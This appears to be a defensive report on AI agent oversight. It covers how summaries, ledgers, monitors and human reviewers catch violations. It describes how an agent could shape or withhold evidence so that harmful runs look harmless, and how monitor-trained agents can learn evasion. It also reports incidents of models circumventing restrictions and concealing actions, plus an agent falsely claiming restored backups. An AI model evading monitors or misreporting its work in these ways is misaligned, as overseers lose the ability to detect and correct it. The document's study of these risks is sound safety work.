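It also scored 0.496 on the τ-bench policies about the number of orders and total payments. Neither policy depends on what the user asked for, so the missing messages can't fully explain this score. A model may be the wrong tool for counting and adding. The researchers used scripts to calculate the correct answers from the stored runs, and a company could do the same for any rule it can state precisely enough to program.

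A monitoring system can also combine scripts and models. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes monitors that judge selected excerpts accompanied by short hints from analysis tools. Across six weak monitors, the hints significantly improved AUC and recall at a 5% false-alarm rate, at little extra cost.

### Choosing the record

A reviewer should first decide which fact would settle the question, then choose a record whose writer had to keep that fact.

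| Question | Record to use |
|---|---|
| Did the agent take a particular action? | A script's list if the log contains full details of each tool call, otherwise a narrative ledger |
| How many times did it act, or how much did it spend? | A program that counts or adds up the stored tool calls |
| Did it contact someone the user had not mentioned? | A narrative ledger that includes the user's request and every recipient |
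| Did the agent or the user make a change? | A ledger that names who took each action, otherwise the transcript |
| What did a message, file or command output contain? | The transcript |
| Did the agent secretly do something harmful? | The transcript |

The last row comes from another test, on SHADE-Arena, in which the reader had to detect hidden harmful tasks instead of checking a stated policy. The 12B model scored 0.560 with the untrained writer's structured ledgers and 0.680 with transcripts, while the 31B model scored 0.751 with transcripts. An instruction to look for hidden tasks does not specify which fact matters, so a ledger may omit it.

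A ledger entry that appears to show a violation is a good reason to open the transcript. A ledger with no such entry clears the agent only if it would have recorded a violation. A company should therefore keep the transcripts after writing ledgers, and a person should read the transcript before making any decision with serious consequences.

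## How could an untrusted agent make harmful activity look harmless in a summary?

Summarisers unintentionally lose facts. An agent trying to get harmful activity past a reviewer could benefit from these losses, because it would only have to act in ways that look ordinary when summarised.

### Many runs share one summary

When a summariser reduces a 200,000-token transcript to 300 tokens, the summary also fits many other runs, because there are far more possible transcripts than possible summaries. This is usually harmless. For example, "The agent freed disk space" fits thousands of clean-up jobs that differ only in their file names. But if one of the runs that fits is a violation, a reviewer who sees only that sentence can't tell which run took place. To pass review, an agent needs only one harmful run that fits a harmless-sounding summary.

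Average quality ratings are weak evidence about whether some harmful runs reliably get harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic's raters found 98% of its computer use summaries complete enough to judge harm. If the same rate held for harmful runs and the failures were random, about two in 100 would get a misleading summary. But if an agent could predict which runs cause the failures and chose only those, all of its harmful runs would. The average on normal traffic would barely change, since the agent's runs would be a tiny part of it. The worst case depends on how well the agent can anticipate the summariser, which ratings of ordinary summaries don't measure.

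Total variation distance has the same weakness when someone estimates it from past violations. In the earlier example with three possible wordings, a perfect reader of clean-up summaries could reach a balanced accuracy of 0.80, partly because only 20% of violating runs led to the summary "Freed disk space". If agents acted so that every violating run led to that summary, the distance would fall from 0.60 to 0.20 and the highest possible balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.60, even though the summariser had not changed.

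### What the agent contributes to its own summary

An agent can influence the summary because it writes much of the text the summariser reads, including the closing report. It also affects the tool results, since it decides which commands to run and writes some of the files it later reads. If it starts sub-agents, it writes their instructions too, so a summariser reading a sub-agent's transcript may mistake the main agent's instructions for the user's.

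The agent has the most influence over how its purpose is described. A log can show that an agent deleted a folder, but rarely why. A summariser that explains the deletion often has to take the reason from the agent's own messages, and that reason may determine whether the reviewer opens the transcript.

### Shaping, ordinary loss and overstatement

Deliberate shaping means an agent acts or writes differently because it expects someone to read an account of the run. In an ordinary loss, the summariser drops a fact without any effort by the agent, as happened in the server run with the instruction to ask first. The overstatement that Smyth and colleagues measured is a third case, since nothing suggests those agents were trying to get past a monitor.

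All of these can give a reviewer the same false sentence. To establish that an agent deliberately shaped its summary, an investigator would have to show that the agent would have behaved differently if it had expected no one to check. As with sandbagging, a single transcript can't settle this unless it contains a confession.

Training can also teach agents to mislead a monitor without planning to. *Write Once, Check Many* cites research by Rudoler and colleagues in which agents trained against a fixed monitor learned to evade it. Such training rewards behaviour that the monitor does not flag, so an agent could acquire misleading habits without reasoning about deception, and searching its chain of thought for a plan to deceive would find nothing.

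Ordinary information loss helps a deceptive agent hide harmful activity, because a reviewer who knows that summaries often leave out instructions can't treat a missing instruction as suspicious. Economists have worked out when a reader can draw conclusions from an omission.

### When a sceptical reader can force disclosure

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box of zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". In the same way, "at least six" must mean exactly six. A seller who expects this reasoning does best by stating the true number.

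In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than the full data would. This means the buyer's estimate is never too low. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either. They must always equal the full-data estimate, so seeing the concealed data wouldn't change them.

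This argument works only if the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and leaves open what happens when the amount of data is uncertain. Later work, reviewed in Jiang's *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), found that full disclosure then fails. In Jiang's example, a new hedge fund trades privately for an unknown period before it seeks investors. The manager can leave out the earliest results, so investors can't rule out earlier losses, however long a record they receive. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) makes the general point that withholding information looks the same as not having it.

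A small calculation applies this to agents. Suppose that a share h of runs is harmful and that the log is missing from a share m of all runs because of technical faults. Agents with a harmless log always show it, and agents with an incriminating log withhold it and blame a fault. The share of harmful runs among those without a log is then

h ÷ [h + m(1 − h)]

If 10% of runs are harmful, none of those runs has a log, and faults never remove logs, then every run without a log is harmful. If faults remove the logs of 5% of harmless runs, 69% of the runs without logs are harmful, and at a 20% fault rate the share is 36%. When harm is rarer, fewer faults are enough to hide it. With 1% of runs harmful, as at the imaginary company, a 2% fault rate lowers the share to 34%.

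Disclosure can also fail when the reader has little time or few choices. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman may report just the most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer can infer that the omitted facts are no better than the worst one reported, but cannot tell how bad they are. A reviewer reading a 200-word summary would be in the same position if the agent could choose what went into it.

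*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) studies readers who must choose among a few actions, like a reviewer who can only close a case or escalate it. In one version of its example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer buys only if they expect it to be at least 0.75. With full disclosure, the buyer buys a quarter of the time. If every seller with a quality above 0.5 discloses only that it is above 0.5, the buyer expects 0.75 on average and buys half the time. The best sellers have no reason to reveal more, because they already make the sale. Full disclosure is still a possible outcome, but the buyer's scepticism no longer guarantees it.

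### How selective evidence sways a rational reader

A sender can gain even when the reader knows exactly how the sender chose the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both start from a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and chooses the investigation, but must report its result honestly.

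If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the judge would convict only those 30 after an investigation that always revealed the truth. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 defendants is then guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, so the judge convicts them all.

In a review of flagged runs, the agent would play the prosecutor's role and try to get the reviewer to close the case. With the same percentages, 100 flagged runs would turn out as follows.

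| Type of run | Summary looks harmless, reviewer closes | Summary looks harmful, reviewer investigates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 harmless | 30 | 0 |
| 70 harmful | 30 | 40 |

The 60% figure is the most that any choice of evidence can achieve. A rational reader's beliefs must average out to the starting probability, so the share of cases in which belief reaches 50% can't exceed 0.30 ÷ 0.50. The maximum is lower for a reader who requires more certainty. At the imaginary company, 495 of the 575 flagged runs are harmless. A reviewer who closes a case only when at least 95% sure that it is harmless would close at most 495 ÷ 0.95 = 521 cases, which could include 26 of the 80 violations. At 99%, the maximum is 500 cases, including five violations.

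An agent benefits from persuading a reviewer only if the reviewer would otherwise do something the agent doesn't want. Reviewers don't open most unflagged runs, so an agent that has avoided a flag gains nothing by supplying evidence of good behaviour and does best if its record stays unremarkable.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender fixes the investigation in advance, that the reader sees this choice, and that the sender can't distort or conceal the result. An agent makes no such commitment, and a reviewer doesn't know how it decides what to write. The limits of 26 and five violations hold only for a reviewer who interprets the summaries correctly, and one who takes shaped summaries at face value could close all 80.

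The disclosure models rule out lying, but an agent can write false statements. Grossman argues that buyers should treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. A reviewer can do the same with any statement by the agent that the log doesn't support, provided the summary identifies those statements.

Other differences favour the reviewer. A seller chooses what the buyer hears, but the agent can only influence a summariser that someone else selected and instructed. The developer also controls the log and can require a fixed record for every run. In the models, the sender has a clear goal and understands its reader, but many agents may have no wish to mislead anyone, or may not know what the summariser will keep. Keeping the summariser's instructions secret, as Anthropic does, makes that harder to predict, but probably less so when the agent and the summariser run on the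 same model and tend to rank the same details as important.

### What developers and testers have seen

In March 2026, OpenAI said that its coding agents had sometimes tried to get around restrictions, and in some cases monitors, to finish their tasks. It had not detected sabotage, scheming or sandbagging in real use, and had seen no evidence of motives beyond the assigned task. This is limited reassurance, because an agent that succeeded in making harmful activity look harmless would not be flagged. However, OpenAI's monitor also reads the chain of thought, and an agent would currently probably have to plan such an attempt there in readable text.

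In August, the NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, referred to recent incidents in which frontier models had taken unsanctioned actions and sometimes behaved deceptively on the open internet. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model tried to conceal evidence of its actions during a test by the institute, without specific instructions to do so. These cases are evidence that models sometimes hide their actions from people, but they don't show how often an agent could get a misleading account past a summariser.

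Nagarajan and colleagues did not test ledgers on agents that tried to get the writer to omit evidence, and they list this as future work. An omission matters more in a ledger than in a summary written for a single review, because every later check relies on the same ledger and would miss the omitted fact.

### Defences and their limits

The strongest protection is to build the record from actions that the harness logged, so that the agent's narration can't replace them. This would expose an agent that claims to have restored a backup when the log contains no successful restore. When Nagarajan and colleagues added each computer-use run's state-changing actions to the structured ledger, AUC rose from 0.743 to 0.855, which closed about three quarters of the gap between the ledger and the full transcript. But the reader then had to process 14,900 tokens, compared with 16,800 for the transcript.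 A log also covers only what passes through the harness, and the agent still chooses the wording inside its tool calls.

Developers should also have the summariser treat everything in the transcript as data, never as instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to read as the same kind of text, and it sometimes confuses them. In *Write Once, Check Many*, the reader's prompt describes the ledger as data and tells the reader to ignore any instructions inside it. The writer needs the same protection because it reads the raw transcript. Such a prompt lowers the risk, but the model may still fail to follow it. It also doesn't help with false statements, because a summariser can treat "the manager approved this" as data and still repeat it as a fact.

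A developer can go further and withhold the agent's account of its actions from the checker. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier replaces a person who would approve each action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool results. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans have used this mode by default since 14 August. The classifier decides whether to block an action and doesn't write summaries, but a company could restrict a summariser's input in the same way.

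The restriction removes useful evidence along with the agent's excuses. Tool results show whether an action succeeded, and the chain of thought may reveal what the agent intended. A company could therefore run one summariser with the agent's text and one without it, then have a person investigate wherever the two summaries differ. If a deletion sounds authorised only in the summary made with the agent's text, the reviewer knows to check whether it was authorised.

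Using several summarisers makes shaping harder, because a harmful run must look ordinary in every summary. If each of three summarisers had a 10% chance of missing a violation and their errors were independent, all three would miss it only once in 1,000 cases. Summarisers built on the same model or given the same instructions, though, are likely to make the same mistakes, and an agent that can anticipate one can probably anticipate the others. OpenAI has several monitors check each run, including some that use older models, which should make their errors less alike. But older models are weaker, and each added monitor can raise more false alarms. If three independent monitors each flagged 5% of harmless runs, together they would flag 14%, giving the imaginary company about 1,400 false alarms a day instead of 495.

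Finally, a reviewer can treat missing evidence as a reason to investigate. A summary leaves out nearly everything, so this works only for facts that the record is supposed to contain. If the harness counts 212 tool calls and the ledger accounts for 180, the reviewer knows that 32 are missing. Milgrom's argument requires that the reader can detect withholding, and the count makes this possible. In a simple version that Nagarajan and colleagues tested on computer-use runs, the reader turned to the transcript whenever a trained ledger writer ran out of space, which happened in 9.4% of runs. The AUC was 0.844, compared with 0.896 for reading every transcript, and the reader used about a quarter as many tokens.

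How much reviewers have to read under this rule depends on how often harmless runs have gaps. If faults remove 2% of the imaginary company's logs and every violating agent withholds its own, reviewers would have to read 298 transcripts a day to find the 100 violations, which would take 56 people. If faults removed only 0.1%, they would have to read 110, which would take 21. More reliable logging therefore reduces the reading, but it can't expose violations that leave no gap in the record, so reviewers also have to open some transcripts at random.

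## How do human reviewers judge when they read the summary first?

Opening a transcript protects against a misleading summary only if the reviewer reads the transcript with an open mind. A reviewer who has just read "routine clean-up, no concerns" already has an explanation for whatever the transcript contains. Research on organisations and automation, most of it older than AI agents, helps explain how reading the summary first affects reviewers. In a few recent experiments, researchers have watched people check agents' work.

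### Conclusions without the evidence

March and Simon (1993; first published 1958), in *Organizations*, use the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from evidence and passing on only the conclusion. The sender knew how doubtful the evidence was, but the recipient can't see that doubt and has to decide how far to trust the sender. An AI monitor does the same when it reports only that "the agent restored the backups". A reviewer may know how often the monitor has been right before, but can't tell from that sentence whether it is right this time.

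The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) documented an example. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia 81.9 seconds into its flight. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage and presented their analysis on slides. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return and killed all seven astronauts.

One slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager could easily take this to mean that the damage estimate was cautious, but "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models. The bottom line of the slide, at the lowest level of the outline, gave the crucial fact that the foam's estimated volume was 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The engineers were therefore relying on a model calibrated with debris 640 times smaller, although later analysis reduced the figure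 to 400. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a senior manager could read this slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives.

The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes even after they had shortened it, but the mission's managers discussed it for only three minutes when they met. Other engineers described their worries in emails that never reached those managers. NASA's problem-reporting database also hid the history of the problem, because it included only the foam strikes that officials had formally declared anomalies. Anthropic's second-stage filter similarly removed correct flags about deleted jobs because they fell outside its main categories.

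The slides were only one cause, and clearer ones might not have changed the decision. The board also blamed schedule pressure, deference to rank and managers who had settled on a conclusion in advance. Managers had turned down the engineers' request for images of the shuttle in orbit, so some of the missing evidence was never collected.

*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) measured a similar loss in controlled experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some participants listened to one-minute economic forecasts, which varied in what they predicted and how reliable they sounded, and passed them on in voice messages. Others then heard either the original or a retelling. Retelling removed about a third of the information about the prediction and about 90% of the information about its reliability. After retelling, weak forecasts came across as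 stronger and strong ones as weaker, so listeners gave them about the same weight.

When asked, the people who passed on the forecasts remembered how reliable the forecasts were and rated reliability as equally important to pass on, but they often didn't think of it while speaking. An on-screen reminder to mention both the forecast and its reliability removed the difference in how often they mentioned each. Adding one phrase had a similarly large effect on the AI summarisers in the pilot with buried risks. The forecast experiment tested human speech, so its rates don't carry over to AI summaries. But a reviewer has the same problem whether a person or an AI leaves out the uncertainty, because a guess then looks like a tested finding and the reviewer can't tell which to discount.

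Graeber and colleagues cite an example of the same mistake in US intelligence, from a 2014 RAND review. The executive summary of the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons omitted several qualifiers that were in the full estimate, and officials treated the estimate's conclusions as more definite as the draft moved up the chain of command.

### What automation does to the person checking it

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms rather than an experiment, Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate and makes those tasks harder. An operator who rarely runs the process loses practice and lacks an up-to-date understanding of it when something goes wrong. People are also poor at watching for rare events for long periods. If a computer makes decisions faster or from more data than a person can handle, the operator can't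 check each one, so they can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. A reviewer with a plausible summary of a 30,000-token run is in much the same position.

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on more automation took longer to decide after the failure. They also had lower situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening, what it meant and what was likely to happen next. They noticed the basic facts about as well as people who had worked without automation, but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer.

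A reviewer who reads a summary makes the same change. If the summary includes the deleted folders and the instruction to ask first, the reviewer may remember both and still not connect them, because the summariser has presented the run as maintenance. This is an inference from a navigation task, and a reviewer has an advantage over those participants because a finished run doesn't change while the reviewer goes back through it.

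Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without a computer aid on a simulated flight task. The aid was highly reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

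A reviewer of agent activity may make similar errors, either overlooking a violation because the summary doesn't mention it or accepting a false reassurance even though the transcript is easy to open. Access to the evidence didn't prevent errors in the flight simulator, so a link to the transcript may not prevent them in agent review.

A monitor's score could also influence a reviewer through anchoring, in which a number seen first pulls a later estimate towards it. In a 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a rigged wheel of fortune and then asking people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. Unlike the wheel's number, a suspicion score contains real information, so a reviewer should give it some weight. But the reviewer might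 count it twice, first as evidence and again as the starting point for interpreting everything else.

### How well people check an agent's work

The most detailed evidence about agents comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser to carry out tasks and answer questions. Its display listed every step, with short summaries and screenshots.

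In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could correct the agent, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In another run, the participant believed a log entry that three items had been added to a shopping basket, but the basket in the browser had only two new items.

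The second study tested three shorter accounts of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements together with the agent's assumptions. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct, and could always consult the original step-by-step display.

| Account | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time | Times participants consulted the original display |
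|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds | 4 |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds | 2 |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds | 8 |

Participants consulted the original display only 14 times in about 105 reviews, and half the participants never used it. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Bainbridge expected this kind of judgement from people who can't check each decision. A flowchart encourages it by showing that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the page. Some participants felt reassured just because evidence was present and did not look at every screenshot supporting a claim.

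The ranking of the three accounts is less certain than the general pattern. Each account came with different tasks, so the checklist may have had easier ones. People who used the checklist also spent more time and returned to the original display more often, so the extra checking may explain some of their higher score.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the step-by-step display and linked the two. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the existing display and four with the new one. They could also search the web, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts below were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

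| Result | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the new display, overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but participants did not catch more of the wrong answers. Those who did catch an error took about 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the old display.

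The change in confidence is more worrying. With the existing display, participants were noticeably less sure when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one. A company could have used that doubt to choose cases for a second reviewer. With the new display, the difference disappeared. The sample is small and the size of the effect very uncertain, but the checklist is a plausible cause. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

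Suppose the reviewer at the imaginary company recognises 13 of every 24 real violations, the same rate at which participants recognised wrong answers. The monitor flags 80 of the day's 100 violations, and the reviewer confirms about 43 of them. The pipeline's recall is therefore about 43%, compared with 80% for the monitor alone.

That calculation is only an illustration, because there is little direct evidence on reviewers of agent transcripts. Participants in these studies checked answers to everyday questions, and no agent was trying to deceive them. In the second and third studies, at least half of the answers were wrong. A reviewer at an AI company, by contrast, reads flagged runs every week, most of them harmless, and looks for conduct that may be deliberate. Participants could also consult the original display throughout, so the studies can't show how many more errors people would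 miss if they had only a summary.

### The case for reading less

Full records don't guarantee good judgement either. Participants who used the existing step-by-step display in the third study accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. In the first study, many found the display wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Participants in the second study ranked the full display last on average for general preference but first for checking an answer, so people may avoid the full record even when they know they should read it.

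Even simple tasks can leave a long record. Data & Society describes a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Their log had 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A person who reads through the routine messages has less attention left for the few decisions that need judgement, so a shorter record could help the hurried reader in the earlier calculation.

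Better presentation can improve accuracy when people know what they are looking for. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about an agent's activity, its output files and the time it had spent on different work. *AgentGUI* reports that participants answered 93% of questions correctly with its interface and 80% with an ordinary dashboard, and were also faster with its interface. The questions were mostly factual, and it is easier to find out which file an agent produced than to decide whether it should have produced it.

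A condensed view can support judgement, as it did in a laboratory that Data & Society observed, where an agent had to classify the leg movements of walking flies from video. The lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they did not, the researcher could see at a glance, without reading any code, that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot worked because an expert had chosen it to test a specific expectation, but it would still look plausible if the agent shifted every label by one video frame.

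In another task at the same laboratory, the agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used the speed of one fly instead, which happened to be close to the true average. The result passed the automatic check, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A summary that reported only the correct result would not have revealed the invalid method, which could have given a wrong average for another group of flies.

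An accurate list of an agent's completed actions would leave out some of what a reviewer needs. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to know what the agent had failed to find and which alternatives it had passed over. In *Atlas* (2026), 14 people reviewed research runs that lasted 84 minutes on average, and a typical run contained about 22 options that the agent had put off and six that it had ruled out.

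### What oversight asks of reviewers

In its primer, Data & Society identifies four conditions for effective oversight. People need to know what the system can do and how it fails, see enough of what it did, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. It argues that developers tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect whether people understand the system and can see what it did. A reviewer who sees only a misleading summary has no reason to stop the agent, even if they can.

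As agents become more reliable, people become complacent and find the remaining failures harder to notice. The same could happen with a reliable summariser. A reviewer who has checked 200 accurate summaries has good reason to trust the next one, but may also have stopped looking for errors.

The primer also warns that people can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Workload alone can put a reviewer in that position. If one person at the imaginary company has to review 575 flags in an eight-hour day, each flag gets 50 seconds. Participants in the third study took almost four minutes per answer with the existing display, and at that pace the company would need about five people to review the flags. Those participants still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, so a company that hires the extra reviewers also needs to measure what they miss.

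## How can a reviewer get from the summary to the raw evidence?

In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could always open the full record but seldom did, perhaps partly because of the effort involved. If a button opens a 30,000-token transcript at the top, the reviewer still has to find the relevant line, and someone with 50 seconds per flag won't look for it. Drill-down means moving from a statement in a summary to the part of the transcript that supports it. In routine review, this has to take seconds. Whether that is possible depends largely on what the company recorded while the agent was running.

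### From one sentence to one tool call

The misleading summary of the server clean-up included the sentence "It later restored the backups it had removed." Suppose a reviewer clicks on that sentence and sees steps 141, 143 and 146 of the run, three restore commands with their results. Two results show success, and the other is an error message showing that no copy of the folder exists. The reviewer has found a false statement in under a minute, but only because the company had already set up several things.

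The record has to come from the harness, because a link to the agent's closing message would have led only to another report of a successful clean-up. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends that the harness write each record to a store the agent can't modify, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. A separate store also keeps steps that disappear from the agent's own history, for instance when the harness returns to an earlier point after an error.

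Existing logs often lack information a reviewer needs. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed stored agent runs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so a reviewer could not have used them to tell whether permission to delete a folder came before the deletion.

Each step also needs an identifier that never changes, such as a combination of run, agent and step numbers. A reviewer can then find step 146 after compaction and distinguish it from a sub-agent's step 146. The harness should store every tool result with the call that produced it, since text inside a result can misstate where the result came from.

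For a link to step 146, software can confirm without using a model that the step exists, that any quoted words match the transcript, and that the source is a tool result instead of the agent's own account. Deciding whether the passage supports the statement takes judgement. If the summariser had linked only steps 141 and 143, both links would have led to successful restores, and the false sentence would have looked well supported. A list of every action on the same folders would help, because it would show three deletions but only two successful restores.

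The link should open the passage together with the steps around it, and show the user's instructions at the top of the screen. The reviewer, who came to check the restoration, then also sees the instruction to ask before touching anything else. They can scroll up to the deletions and find that the agent never asked. The summary contained no statement about permission, so no link could have led the reviewer to this problem.

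The reviewer may then want to know whether other agents have deleted backups on the same server, which requires searching across transcripts. Several transcript-analysis tools, including Inspect Scout and Transluce's Docent, let users go from a finding back to the passage behind it, and so does the software Pilditch and colleagues built.

A reviewer who lacks permission to open the transcript can't check the summary against it. If getting permission takes a day, the reviewer will either decide from the summary or leave the case open while colleagues build on the agent's work.

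### The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph

A model that chooses the links can choose badly, especially if the relevant passages are far apart. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose organising the record before a monitor reads it, in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), works on an agent's transcript or a repository (the stored code of a software project).

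The software first uses fixed rules to divide the material into pieces of evidence. Each piece keeps its original text, an identifier and its location in the source. The software then groups the pieces into behaviours. In a transcript, a behaviour consists of a demand, an action and a response. In the server run, one behaviour might contain the request to free space, the command that deleted a backup (along with the command's result), and the agent's message about the deletion. In a repository, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result.

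Related behaviours form a group called a scope, and the software draws arrows between scopes where the evidence shows an explicit connection. The software builds the graph without a language model, so the same transcript always produces the same graph, and the process can't introduce made-up quotations.

Next, the software presents the graph in a form suited to the task. For a transcript, it displays the behaviours scope by scope, in their original order, and marks the scope of the latest behaviour as current and the others as history. For a repository, the monitor selects files using a ranking based on the task document. The software finds the scopes in those files that match the document, adds everything one arrow away from them, and shows the result alongside the relevant code and passages of the document.

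The monitor reads these views, lists decisions that the user should check and cites the evidence for each. The model must still judge what each decision means. In the server run, the method should make the breach easier to notice by putting the deletions near the request they were meant to fulfil, but the monitor would still have to recognise that the agent needed permission.

### Testing whether monitors find the right evidence

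Sun and colleagues also built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, with three parts of 100 examples each.

- SpecGAP tests whether a monitor notices choices that the user never specified. The researchers deleted 484 requirements from task documents and left the code unchanged. One deleted requirement was a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking of AI models.
- SilentSwap tests whether a monitor notices code that departs from its documentation. The researchers made five changes in each repository, such as accepting answers with a similar meaning where the document required an exact match. The projects' existing tests still passed, so a report that all tests had passed would have been true and of no help.
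- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor sees the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision. In one example, the agent's clean-up risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Only FeedbackTrace uses agent transcripts, which average about 54,000 tokens. The other two parts test whether a monitor can trace a requirement to the code that implements or violates it.

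Eight models did each task twice, once with direct access to the material and once with the graph. The table averages the published scores, which all run from 0 to 1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a monitor's answers that are correct. If a monitor lists six missing requirements and three of them are among the five that the researchers deleted, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.55.

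| Part | What the score measures | Direct access | With graph | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identifying the missing requirements (F1) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 7 of 8 |
| SpecGAP | Quality of its questions to the user about gaps it identified | 0.75 | 0.83 | 7 of 8 |
| SpecGAP | Locating the code that shows each gap (F1) | 0.39 | 0.48 | 8 of 8 |
| SilentSwap | Naming the code responsible for a change | 0.34 | 0.43 | 8 of 8 |
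| SilentSwap | Explaining how the behaviour changed | 0.41 | 0.44 | 7 of 8 |
| SilentSwap | Overlap between the lines it cited and the lines that changed | 0.41 | 0.56 | 8 of 8 |
| FeedbackTrace | Agreement with the reference account of the decision | 0.42 | 0.47 | 7 of 8 |
| FeedbackTrace | Whether its evidence was valid, direct and sufficient | 0.49 | 0.54 | 7 of 8 |
| FeedbackTrace | Share of sessions in which it cited at least one piece of the reference evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 8 of 8 |

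The graph raised 67 of the 72 individual scores, left one unchanged and lowered four. Even with the graph, a monitor can find the right passage and misread it. GPT-5.6 Terra cited the reference evidence in more sessions with the graph (58%, compared with 54% without it), but its account of the decision became slightly less accurate and its evidence as a whole slightly weaker. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got better at locating the code in SpecGAP but slightly worse at identifying the missing requirements and asking about them.

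Retrieving connected excerpts doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues also adapted RepoGraph, an existing method that fetches related pieces of code, for the two repository tasks. Models scored lower with it than with direct access in 41 of 48 comparisons.

Three of the models also cited correctly less often in longer sessions. When they read the transcript directly, the average share of FeedbackTrace sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest third. The graph raised this share by 11 percentage points in the longest third, where a reviewer most needs reliable links.

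The best monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in only 61 of the 100 sessions. In the other 39, a reviewer who followed every link would not have reached any passage in the reference evidence. Monitors might do better with more reasoning, since all eight models ran with it turned off or set low. But FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, and monitors may do worse on decisions that nobody noticed.

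These scores measure how well the AI monitors performed. People checked the reference answers, and the monitors were scored by fixed rules or by two other AI models. The researchers did not measure whether human reviewers who receive the monitor's findings make better decisions or open more of the evidence.

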